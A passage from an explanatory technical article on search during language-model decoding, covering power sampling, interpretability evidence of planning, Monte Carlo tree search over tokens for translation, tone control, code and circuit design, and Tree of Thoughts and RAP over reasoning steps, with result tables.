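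3. Compare the old and new versions. The chance of keeping the new one depends on the ratio of their probabilities, raised to the fourth power, with a correction for how easily the model generates each version.
4. After ten such attempts, add the next block and repeat.

For answers of typical length, this generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. It needs no reward, no checker and no training.

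Ji and colleagues estimate the missing factor more directly. Their program takes eight candidates at a time, generates eight trial continuations of each, and measures how probable the continuations are. They compared several methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model, using MATH500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
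|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Most probable of 32 samples | 68.4% | 51.2% | 34.3% |
| Majority voting, 16 samples | 78.9% | 59.1% | 38.4% |
| Karan and Du's sampler | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Ji and colleagues' sampler | 75.8% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Reward training on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Sharpening recovers much of what reward training adds, and outside mathematics it sometimes does better. But most of the improvement comes from the low temperature, which requires no extra computation. On MATH500, the low temperature accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Karan and Du's method gains, and majority voting beats both samplers. Ji and colleagues' method mainly improves speed, taking 0.22 minutes per problem instead of 2.5. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a similar gain from a third sampler, which extends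 many candidates in parallel and copies the promising ones.

Karan and Du's sampler did less well on harder problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on two small Qwen3 models. It added 2 to 3 points on MATH500, but on the AIME contest problems it was no better overall than greedy decoding. With the larger model, it scored 16.7 per cent on AIME 2024 and 20.4 per cent on AIME 2025, while greedy decoding scored 20.0 and 23.3 per cent. The share of AIME answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent.

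Such failures are unsurprising, since the power distribution lies partway between sampling and searching for the mode. In the earlier translation example, the empty text had probability 0.0005, and a million good translations had a probability of about one in a million each. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power gives the empty text more than 60,000 times the combined weight of the good translations, so an exact sampler would return it almost every time.

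The samplers in use are far from exact. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that Karan and Du's method in practice accepts almost only changes that raise the probability. The parallel sampler started with 64 candidates, but within 64 tokens only about eight still carried much weight. Talwar and colleagues got most of the same gains by keeping the most probable partial texts at regular intervals and copying them, which amounts to a randomized beam search. They also trained models to match the power distribution much more closely than any sampler does, but the gains over low-temperature sampling were erratic and limited to certain models and tasks. Accuracy therefore seems to depend little on matching the power distribution.

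*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from training on the output of a parallel sampler. With a single answer per question, the trained model achieved 94 per cent of the gain that the untrained model got from 16 candidates. The target exponent was α = 4, but the trained models reached only about 1.2 to 2, which also suggests that the exact target matters little. The main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is known to improve even when trained on rewards unrelated to correctness, so its gains are weak evidence for any particular method. However, models from other families also improved.

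### Evidence of planning inside networks

The theory describes what an ideal network would compute, so researchers test real networks by looking for internal activity that represents a later word and changing that activity to see whether the output changes.

The best-known case comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), the model had two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", in preparation before it began the second line. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the line ended in "habit" when the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", and in "jaguar"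 when they suppressed the activity for the rhyme itself.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning than finding a future word in the network. The word's internal representation must cause the model both to write the word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). They tested five Qwen3 models on sentences such as the one about financial records. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, correctly chose "an" more than 80 per cent of the time. Switching off its features for "accountant" made it worse at choosing "an". Amplifying such features fivefold helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sentences they had got wrong, so these models had the relevant information but used it too little.

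Planning over a whole line was much rarer. The larger Qwen3 models rhymed more than half of their couplets, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that the coming rhyme shaped the words before it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the future rhyme from the network's activity at the line break in all three model families they studied. Changing that activity affected the rhyme in only one model, Google's Gemma-3-27B. The others relied throughout on the rhyme word in the first line.

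*What's the plan?* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, reporting implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Adding activity associated with a particular rhyme to a model changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. This shows that the models can write towards an inserted rhyme, but it's weaker evidence that they normally choose one in advance. In all these studies, the planned word is at most a line away, whereas a mathematical solution can depend on a choice made thousands of tokens earlier.

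### Where the lookahead fails

A path-finding puzzle shows how a network can fail to learn lookahead. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) gave models a list of connections between numbered points, forming several separate paths from one starting point. Given the start and a goal, the model has to write out the path that joins them. Suppose the paths are 7–12–30–4 and 7–25–9–41, and the goal is 41. The only hard step is choosing between 12 and 25, which requires tracing the path back from 41. After 25, the model can look up each next point in the list.

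*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) recounts that the three models Bachmann and Nagarajan tested did no better than chance at this, even with only two paths of five points. Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing, the standard practice of showing the model the correct earlier tokens at each training step. Given the correct 25, the model learns to look up 9 and then 41 without learning to trace a path. Only the first step can then teach it to look ahead, and a single token is too weak a signal. The difficulty disappears if the model writes the path backwards from the goal, because each point has only one possible predecessor.

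Blondel and colleagues attribute the failure to a different cause, the difficulty of fully minimizing the next-token objective. Their equivalence also covers ordinary training on example texts, so a network that reached that minimum would give 25 the right probability. Both explanations are compatible with the experiment, and under either one the trained model's first step is a guess.

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) changed the training to teach lookahead directly. At chosen positions, the network runs several extra steps before it outputs a single token. In each step it feeds its internal state back in as input without converting it to a token, so it doesn't have to commit to one continuation. The network learns to use these steps to predict the next several tokens of the correct answer, and later steps can revise earlier ones.

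Sudoku shows why this helps. The first empty cell may allow both 1 and 3, while a later cell in the same row allows only 3, so the first must be 1. The table gives the accuracy of small two-layer networks that Noci and colleagues trained from scratch. The middle column is for networks that had the same number of extra steps but were not trained to use them to predict future tokens.

| Task | Ordinary training | Extra steps only | Latent lookahead |
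|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Finding a connection in a graph | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Maze | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

A larger network with 32 layers and ordinary training didn't close the gap, reaching only 80 per cent accuracy on the small Sudoku. But when Noci and colleagues added latent lookahead to two existing language models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, the results on mathematics and logic were mixed and about the same as without it. The findings therefore show that next-token training can fail to teach useful lookahead, but they don't yet show how to add it to a general-purpose model.

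### When external search can add something

If a network computed the ideal scores for a goal, sampling from it would already produce texts in the right proportions, and a search guided by the same goal would have nothing to correct. External search can help when its goal differs from the one the network was trained on, or when the network approximates the ideal scores badly.

In the arithmetic example, the original model writes the correct answer, A-D, 18 per cent of the time, because its probabilities reflect typical text instead of correctness. A program that draws ten samples and checks each one will find A-D 86 per cent of the time. After the reward training described above, a single sample is correct 69 per cent of the time, so searching improves the result less.

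The path puzzle is a case of poor approximation. Suppose the model gives both first steps a probability of 0.5 and then follows the connections without error. Both complete paths are equally probable, so even an exhaustive search for the most probable text can't favor the correct one. A program that checks which path ends at the goal solves the puzzle after trying two branches. In both examples, the improvement comes from information that the model's probabilities don't contain.

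Real mathematical problems may require correcting only a small number of decisions. Zhang and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter model with a version of it trained by reward, on 120 AIME problems. The original solved 10.0 per cent per attempt and the trained version 19.3 per cent. They let the original write the answers, but inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4 per cent, nearly the whole gain. When they kept the same opening word but used the original model's first choice at the later points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7 per cent. A search over the original model's tokens would therefore need an estimate of value other than that model's own probabilities to find the better choices.

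## How has Monte Carlo tree search been applied to token choices?

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the search method used in AlphaZero, combines a policy with estimates of value, so it can favour a token the model gives a low probability if the texts that follow it score well. Since 2021 researchers have tried it on translations, reviews, computer programs and electronic circuits, treating each token as a move.

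### The four steps

MCTS grows its tree one node at a time and adds most nodes where earlier results were good. AlphaZero's version repeats four steps:

1. Selection: start at the current position and go down the tree, taking the move with the highest selection score at each node, until reaching a position that the search hasn't examined yet.
2. Expansion: run the network on this position and add a branch for each possible move, labelled with the probability that the policy gives it.
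3. Evaluation: take the network's value estimate for the position, or the actual result if the game is over.
4. Backing up: return along the path to the starting position. For every move on the path, add one to its visit count and include the new value in its average.

One round of these steps is called a simulation. Older versions of MCTS estimated a position's value with roll-outs, which play random moves to the end of the game. The "Monte Carlo" in the name refers to this randomness. AlphaZero replaced roll-outs with its value network.

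After a fixed number of simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits and starts again from the new position. Visit counts are more reliable than average values because a single lucky visit can give a move a high average, but a move gets many visits only if its average stays high over repeated simulations.

### How the search selects a move

The selection score comes from a formula known as PUCT:

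score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here s is the current node and a is a possible move. Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that took move a from s. P(a | s) is the policy's probability for a, N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through s, N(s, a) is how many of them took a, and c is a constant that the developers choose. The second term is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves that have a high probability under the policy and that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often.

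Suppose that c is 1 and 16 simulations have passed through a node with three moves, so √N(s) is 4.

| Move | Probability | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.6 × 4/13 = 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Y | 0.3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Z | 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.20 | 0.40 |

The search selects Y, although the policy gives X a higher probability. If the new simulation returns a value of 0.1, Y's average falls to 0.40 and its score to 0.65, which is still the highest. After a second result of 0.1, Y's score is 0.55 and the search goes back to X, whose score is now 0.60. A larger c would spread the visits more widely.

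### Text as a game for one player

Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search*, describe translation as a decision process. The state is the source sentence plus the translation so far. Each move adds one token from the vocabulary, and its effect is certain because neither chance nor an opponent is involved. The reward is zero until the program adds the end marker, when it becomes the score of the finished translation. For other tasks, the prompt takes the place of the source sentence.

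The language model supplies the policy, but developers have to add a way to estimate the value of an unfinished text. They can train a value network or use a roll-out, which means completing the text with the language model and scoring the result.

Many systems limit the search to the 3 to 50 most probable tokens at each node, because the full vocabulary is too large to cover. With 50 simulations, for example, a search can visit fewer than one in 600 tokens of a 32,000-token vocabulary. These systems therefore can't find a text that continues with any other token.

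Even with three tokens per node, the search doesn't reach far ahead. The first three levels of such a tree have 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 nodes, so 50 simulations spread evenly would run out at the fourth token, after about three words. MCTS gets deeper only by exploring less promising branches less, and it relies on the value estimates to identify them.

Leblond and colleagues measure the computation MCTS needs by counting runs of the network. If one network supplies both the policy and the value, MCTS with S simulations per token needs S × T runs to generate a text of T tokens. With 50 simulations per token, a 500-token answer takes 25,000 runs, compared with 500 for greedy decoding. If each simulation instead completes the text with a roll-out, the total rises to about six million runs, because each of the 25,000 simulations has to generate all the remaining tokens. Silver and colleagues report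 that AlphaZero examined 40,000 positions a second in shogi and 16,000 in Go, which made a large number of simulations practical, but a large language model takes much longer to process each node.

### Translation

Leblond and colleagues tested MCTS on translation from English into German and French. They trained an ordinary translation model and used greedy decoding to translate the training sentences with it. They then scored these translations and trained a second network with two outputs, one that imitated the first model's probabilities and one that predicted the final score from each unfinished translation.

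The experiments used several measures of quality. BLEU requires a human translation, which isn't available when a system translates a new sentence. Multilingual BERTScore compares the translation with the source sentence, using a network that represents words from both languages in the same way. Value-guided beam search, in the table below, ranks partial translations by a mixture of their probability and their estimated value. All methods had 50 network runs per token except greedy decoding, plain beam search (which gets worse with wide beams) and MCTS with roll-outs (which needs far more computation).

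| Method | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | Multilingual BERTScore, German | Multilingual BERTScore, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 25.99 | 38.70 | 83.02 | 84.22 |
| Beam search | 27.75 | 39.24 | 83.40 | 84.48 |
| Value-guided beam search | 27.17 | 39.33 | 85.10 | 85.80 |
| MCTS with a value network | 27.47 | 39.12 | 84.97 | 86.31 |
| Best of 50 samples | – | – | 85.11 | 86.12 |
| MCTS with roll-outs | – | – | 85.76 | 86.87 |

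MCTS did not beat plain beam search on BLEU, despite using more than ten times as much computation. It clearly beat beam search on the multilingual score, but best-of-N with 50 samples did about as well. When MCTS used 300 runs per token, sampling scored higher in both languages, at 85.89 against 85.27 for German and 86.90 against 86.66 for French. This comparison somewhat favours sampling, which used the actual score to choose between finished translations, while MCTS used only the network's estimate of it.

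The poor results on BLEU came from the value network. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions of BLEU were off by 0.112 on average. The error was still 0.111 when the network was given the complete translation, so unfinished translations were not the main cause. It fell to 0.065 when the network was given the human translation in place of the source sentence, and to 0.002 when it was given both the human translation and the complete output. Without the human translation, the network had to predict what a human translator would write, which is the same problem as translating the sentence.

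The gains on the multilingual score also call for caution, because the search optimized the same score used to evaluate it. Human translations score only 81.36 for German and 82.83 for French, lower than greedy decoding. Leblond and colleagues found that the score encourages word-for-word translation, which helps at first but leads to unnatural sentences when taken too far. Mild optimization still seems useful. When they combined the original translation model with the value network for the multilingual score, MCTS reached a BLEU of 40.31 for French, a point above beam search and higher than any method that optimized BLEU directly.

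### Controlling tone and content

A classifier that recognizes a quality in text, such as a positive tone, can also supply the reward. *PPL-MCTS* (Chaffin, Claveau and Kijak, 2022) used one to steer GPT-2 models without retraining them for each tone. The program ran 50 simulations per token to write product reviews meant to be positive or negative and short texts meant to express an emotion.

For the reviews, the search mostly skipped roll-outs and applied the classifier to unfinished text. A separate classifier then measured how often the finished reviews had the right tone. Three French speakers also rated 50 reviews per method from 1 to 5. Perplexity in the table is lower when another language model gives the text a higher probability, which usually means the text is more fluent.

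| Method, French reviews | Right tone | Perplexity | Human rating, tone | Human rating, readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL-MCTS | 89% | 5.0 | 4.43 | 4.05 |
| Best of 50 samples | 92% | 14.3 | 4.00 | 2.83 |
| GeDi | 94% | 8.0 | 4.46 | 4.19 |

Choosing from 50 samples satisfied the classifier slightly more often than tree search did, but human readers found the results much harder to read. The samples came from top-p sampling at temperatures of 1.0 to 1.2, and a lower temperature would probably have made them more fluent. GeDi uses no lookahead but did as well as tree search. It adjusts the probability of each next token using a small language model trained on labelled reviews.

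Generating ten more tokens in each simulation before applying the classifier raised accuracy on the French reviews from 89 to 95 per cent. Roll-outs of five tokens gave most of this improvement, and longer ones added little.

A classifier trained on finished texts is not an ideal value function, because it scores what has been written and not what is likely to follow. A better candidate is the value network from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm developers have commonly used to train chat models by reward. PPO trains this network alongside the language model to predict the final reward from an unfinished text, and developers usually throw it away when training ends.

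Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept the value network and used it to guide MCTS. Their method, PPO-MCTS, runs 50 simulations per token and considers the 50 most probable tokens at each node. It starts each unvisited token with the estimated value of the text before it, whereas standard MCTS starts it at zero. Values in these models can be in the tens, so with a starting value of zero, the first token with a positive value would beat every unvisited one and the search would turn into greedy decoding.

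One task was to continue a negative opening in a positive tone. Sampling from the PPO-trained model succeeded 52 per cent of the time, and PPO-MCTS succeeded 87 per cent of the time. On the opposite task, continuing a positive opening in a negative tone, the success rates were 65 and 91 per cent. Human raters also preferred the tone of the PPO-MCTS texts, by 49 to 27 per cent on the first task and 47 to 29 per cent on the second.

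The experiment tested a weak version of best-of-N, which appeared useless at 51 and 66 per cent with 50 samples. If half of all samples have the right tone, a set of 50 will usually contain many good ones, and any competent scorer would find one. Liu and colleagues chose the winner with the value network, which was evidently poor at ranking finished texts. The experiment therefore shows that tree search improved on sampling, but provides little evidence about whether it improves on best-of-N with a good scorer.

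On a more general chat task, the gain was small. The average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75, and human raters preferred PPO-MCTS by a margin of 5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues estimate that with S simulations, the method needs about 2S times as much computation as ordinary decoding, or 100 times as much with 50 simulations, because the value network is separate and as large as the language model. Keeping the part of the tree below the chosen token avoids some of this computation.

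They also tested which parts of the method mattered on the chat task. Replacing the value network with the reward model, which had learned to score complete answers, gave an average reward of 1.70, slightly worse than no search. Keeping the value network but dropping the tree, and so choosing each token by its estimated value alone, gave 0.89. Single value estimates seem too noisy to follow directly, and MCTS makes them usable by averaging many of them and giving weight to the model's own probabilities.

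### Programs that pass tests

Code offers a more reliable reward because it can be run against test cases. *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used test results as the reward in a method called PG-TD. A survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), describes PG-TD's main innovation as evaluating nodes with test results instead of a neural network.

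PG-TD considers only the three most probable tokens at each node, because an unlikely token in a program often causes a syntax error. To evaluate a node, it has the model complete the program greedily and runs the result on the available tests. The reward is the share of tests passed. PG-TD values each token choice by the highest reward found below it instead of the average, which suits a task where one working program is enough.

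PG-TD builds a single tree from the problem description and returns the best complete program it has found, unlike the systems that search again before every token. It therefore needs about as much computation as drawing the same number of samples. If the greedy completion of a node begins with a certain token, the child node for that token has the same completion, so PG-TD can reuse it instead of generating it again. This and a second form of reuse cut the computing time by 40 per cent.

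The table shows the average share of hidden tests each method passed using GPT-Neo, a small open model further trained on programming problems. Sampling with filtering is best-of-N with the available tests as the scorer. This method and PG-TD could each generate 256 programs.

| Method | Introductory problems | Interview problems | Competition problems | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 14.3% | 9.8% | 6.4% | 5.7% |
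| Sampling with filtering | 27.7% | 24.9% | 12.6% | 25.3% |
| PG-TD | 29.3% | 25.7% | 13.6% | 26.1% |

Most of the improvement over beam search came from using the tests, which sampling with filtering also does. The tree added 0.8 to 1.6 points. PG-TD fully solved 8 of the 165 CodeContests problems, and sampling with filtering solved 7. The models were very weak by 2026 standards, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between the methods is still informative.

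Changing the reward changes which outputs the search selects, without retraining the model. When Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for length, the average program shrank from 248 to 191 characters, while the share of tests passed fell only slightly, from 23.1 to 22.8 per cent.

### Tokens or sentences as moves

In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) built TS-LLM, a tree-search framework in which each move can be a single token or a whole sentence. They trained a value network for each task on the model's own outputs, using the final reward as the target.

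The shape of the tree depends on whether each move is a token or a sentence. With tokens, the program can list all the likely moves, but the tree is deep. TS-LLM's token tree was up to 50 tokens wide and 64 deep. With sentences, a school-level mathematics problem needs a depth of only 8, but there are too many possible sentences to list, so TS-LLM samples a few at each node and can never reach the others. In Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 from four numbers, accuracy rose from 42 to 75 per cent when the program sampled up to 50 sentences per node instead of 6.

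Feng and colleagues searched over individual tokens only for a task without clear steps, writing responses that a reward model would score highly. The language model was the smallest GPT-2, with 125 million parameters.

| Method | Average reward | Network runs per response |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.32 | 58 |
| Always the token with the highest value | −1.30 | 62 |
| Best of several samples | 1.52 | 580 |
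| AlphaZero-style MCTS | 2.22 | 186 |

Tree search was better than best-of-N here and needed a third as many runs. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, following the value estimates without a tree was worse than ignoring them. But ordinary training achieved more than search. After PPO training on the same task, greedy decoding reached 2.53 with no search while answering. One round of training on the tree search's outputs raised greedy decoding to 1.87, and further search raised the result to 2.67.

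On sentence-level tasks, the search's advantage depended on the problem. In Game of 24, AlphaZero-style search solved 63 per cent using 412 tokens, while sampling several solutions and taking a vote weighted by a trained scorer solved 51 per cent using 684. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, the two methods were about equal at 52 per cent, and Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* that the search's accuracy falls at larger budgets. TS-LLM never ran the same task with both token and sentence moves, so it doesn't show which is better in general.

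### Circuit design

Most later work with MCTS searches over units larger than single tokens. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, lists token-level methods but describes most current systems as searching over reasoning steps or partial solutions. The remaining token-level work tends to involve strict formats or specialized outputs. For example, *TruncProof* (2026) generates structured data within a length limit.

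*EXPLORE* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applies token-level MCTS to the design of power converters, circuits that change one voltage into another. A small language model writes out which components connect to which, and a circuit simulator measures the resulting voltage and efficiency. The reward is 1 if both match the target and decreases as the error in either grows. The search follows the basic method of PG-TD, in which the model completes each unfinished design before the simulator tests it.

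EXPLORE's main addition is to skip tokens that involve no real choice. More than half the tokens in a circuit description only keep the format correct. Whenever the model gives one token a probability of at least 0.99, the program adds it without creating a branch. This avoids 24 to 48 per cent of the simulator runs, and the remaining branches mostly represent decisions about the circuit. Searching ordinary text may waste effort in the same way, since a few tokens made most of the difference in the AIME experiment described earlier.

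Zhou and colleagues tested the methods on 100 target designs with six components. Each method could generate up to 100 designs per target, and a design succeeded if its voltage ratio and efficiency were both within 0.01 of the target's.

| Method | 1,000 training circuits | 32,000 training circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 5% | 12% |
| Beam search, width 20 | 13% | 32% |
| Sampling with filtering | 20% | 33% |
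| MCTS that ignores the model's probabilities | 17% | 31% |
| EXPLORE | 52% | 65% |

This advantage over sampling is much larger than PG-TD's. The simulator gives partial credit for a near miss, so the search can improve a promising design step by step, and skipping the forced tokens lets it look further ahead. Without the model's probabilities, the search did no better than sampling.

The usual objection that tree search takes too much computing time hardly applies here, because generating a design takes 0.19 seconds, while simulating it takes about 4 seconds even when the program can reuse some earlier results. Running the language model more often adds relatively little time, and a method that needs fewer simulations saves time. In a chatbot, the language model accounts for most of the computing time, and no simulator can measure whether an answer is good.

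In all these systems, the gains came from searching for a high translation score, a positive tone, a working program or an accurate circuit rather than for the most probable text. The evidence that the tree itself helped is weaker than the evidence that the outside score did. Best-of-N with the same score nearly matched MCTS in translation and programming, and a tree was far better than a well-matched sampling method only in circuit design.

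## What changes when the branches are reasoning steps instead of tokens?

Since 2023, most tree search with language models has used moves longer than a single token. A move may be an equation, a sentence or a block of several thousand tokens, and the model finishes writing it before the search compares it with the alternatives. Researchers made this change because most single tokens involve no real choice, many others affect only the wording, and a half-written sentence is hard to judge.

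### Why single tokens make poor moves

The entropy of the next-token probabilities measures how open a choice is:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and about 0.69 when two tokens have half each. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured it at more than a million positions in the reasoning that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME problems. At just over half of the positions the entropy was below 0.01. If only two tokens were possible, the more probable one would then have a probability of about 99.9 per cent or more. Only a fifth of the positions had an entropy above 0.672, which is roughly that of the earlier choice between A (0.6) and B (0.4). *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with the 60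 per cent of tokens that had the lowest entropy contributing almost nothing to the total.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, express the same idea as a branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. This is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. It was between 1.23 and 1.35 for six models based on Meta's Llama, answering science and mathematics questions. The sampling settings, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, lower it somewhat. A factor of 1.23 amounts to an even choice between two tokens about once every three tokens. A 500-token answer would still have about 1.23⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁵, possible paths, but a search over tokens has to pass through many forced moves to reach each choice.

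The branching factor usually falls as a text gets longer, so Yang and colleagues recommend branching early. They also found that accuracy dropped when they kept the first 200 tokens of an answer and sampled a new ending. This is puzzling because, by the chain rule, a sampled beginning with a newly sampled ending is another sample from the model and should be correct as often as any other. The drop may therefore come from some detail of the experiment.

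Many choices between plausible tokens don't affect the reasoning either. High-entropy tokens are often words such as "however", "suppose" and "wait", and Wang, Yu and colleagues regard them as forks where the reasoning can change direction. In their tests, lowering the temperature at these positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. But *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens served to plan the solution, while many of the rest only varied the phrasing or the calculation. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where the uncertainty is between "company" and "company's". Researchers still disagree about what high entropy indicates, according to *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). If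 two branches differ only in wording, a tree search that explores both does twice the computation to reach the same result.

A scorer also has little information for judging a solution that stops at "Suppose that the". A finished equation is much easier to judge, because the scorer can check whether it is correct and whether it helps solve the problem.

### How long a move should be

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) calls a longer move a thought. It recommends making each thought small enough that the model can produce varied, promising candidates, and big enough that the model can judge whether it leads towards a solution. A single token is usually too small and a whole book too big.

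Longer moves make the tree much shallower. A solution of 500 tokens is only 20 moves deep if each move is a sentence of 25 tokens. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10¹¹² sequences of 25 tokens, so the program has to sample possible moves, as in TS-LLM, instead of listing them all. If the model writes the right step 5 per cent of the time, four samples will include it 19 per cent of the time and 32 samples 81 per cent of the time.

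Independent samples may also repeat one another, especially when the steps are short. For short steps, Yao and colleagues instead ask the model to list several different options in one reply.

### Tree of Thoughts

Yao and colleagues tested their method on Game of 24 with OpenAI's GPT-4, without any further training. Each solution consists of three equations, and each equation combines two of the remaining numbers. Starting from 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might write 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, then 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and finally 4 × 6 = 24. The search works as follows:

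1. Give GPT-4 the remaining numbers and ask it to propose next equations.
2. For each proposal, ask GPT-4 three times whether the numbers left over can still make 24. It answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", after trying a few combinations or noticing that the numbers are too big or too small.
3. Keep the five partial solutions with the best ratings and repeat until they have three equations.

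The table gives the results on 100 fairly hard games. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Majority voting over 100 chains | 9% |
| Best of 100 chains, chosen by a perfect checker | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one partial solution | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five | 74% |

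The improvement from 4 to 74 per cent compares a tree search with a single attempt. A better baseline is the 49 per cent reached by generating 100 chains per game, which is realistic because a few lines of code can check whether an equation makes 24. The tree search solved 25 more games out of 100 than this baseline and generated slightly fewer tokens per game (5,500 against 6,700), but it cost more ($0.74 against $0.47) and made many more separate requests to the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the search at about 70 nodes per game with four requests each, or roughly 280 requests in total.

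Checking each equation helps because about 60 per cent of the chains failed at the first one. The tree search can drop a bad first equation immediately and try several continuations of a good one, whereas independent sampling starts from the beginning every time.

Game of 24 suits this approach unusually well. It divides into steps, and an ordinary program could try every way to combine four numbers in three steps, since there are at most 3,888. On 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a simple version of the method raised GPT-4's score only from 86 to 90 per cent. In a writing task, GPT-4 rated the coherence of the tree search's passages at 7.56 out of 10, compared with 6.93 for passages written in a single attempt with a plan. When the model instead revised one draft up to five times, without a tree, the score was 7.67.

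An experiment on small crosswords gave some evidence that going back is useful. The search filled in 60 per cent of the words correctly, but only 20 per cent when it could not return to an earlier position. The restricted version also had to stop after 20 steps instead of 100, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of going back.

Yao and colleagues also split the work on Game of 24 between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5. When GPT-4 proposed the equations and GPT-3.5 evaluated them, the search solved 64 per cent of the games. With the roles reversed, it solved 31 per cent. GPT-4's evaluations could not make up for GPT-3.5's poorer proposals, because the search can only choose among the steps proposed.

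### A model as its own simulator

In chess, the rules determine the position after each move. Reasoning problems often lack such rules, so in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023), the language model both proposes a move and predicts its result. The method, RAP (Reasoning via Planning), applies Monte Carlo tree search to these reasoning steps. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking coloured blocks, the model might propose "pick up the orange block" and then describe the new arrangement. In a mathematics problem, a move is a smaller question and its result is the answer to that question.

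RAP can score a step in several ways. It can use the probability of the step, the share of several sampled answers that agree, or the probability that the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct. For Blocksworld, it also counts how many of the goal's conditions the predicted arrangement meets. At each node, the search selects the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w × √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)).

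The symbols mean the same as in AlphaZero's formula, with w in place of c, but the exploration bonus doesn't include the policy's probability for the move. The model has already influenced the search by proposing the moves.

Hao and colleagues mainly used LLaMA-33B, an early Meta model. The Blocksworld columns show puzzles that need four or six moves. When the model samples ten plans for a puzzle, the puzzle counts as solved if any of them is correct. The GSM8K result uses majority voting instead.

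| Method | Blocksworld, 4 moves | Blocksworld, 6 moves | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 2% | 0% | 29.4% |
| Ten chains of thought | 7% | 0% | 46.8% |
| RAP, ten iterations | 86% | 26% | 48.6% |

On GSM8K, RAP gained 19.2 points over a single chain but only 1.8 over voting. Combining the answers from its iterations raised the score to 51.6 per cent. The small advantage over voting may not hold when both methods use the same amount of computation, because one RAP iteration samples several smaller questions and answers each of them several times, which takes more computation than one chain.

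The advantage in Blocksworld is far too large for such differences in compute to explain easily. In Blocksworld, the search could measure progress by counting the goal conditions met, while in GSM8K it had to rely on the model's own confidence and its evaluation of each step.

### How process reward models learn to judge a step

A process reward model is a network that developers train to score each step of an unfinished solution. At first they collected labels from people who marked every step as right or wrong, which is slow and expensive. A common alternative obtains the labels from roll-outs:

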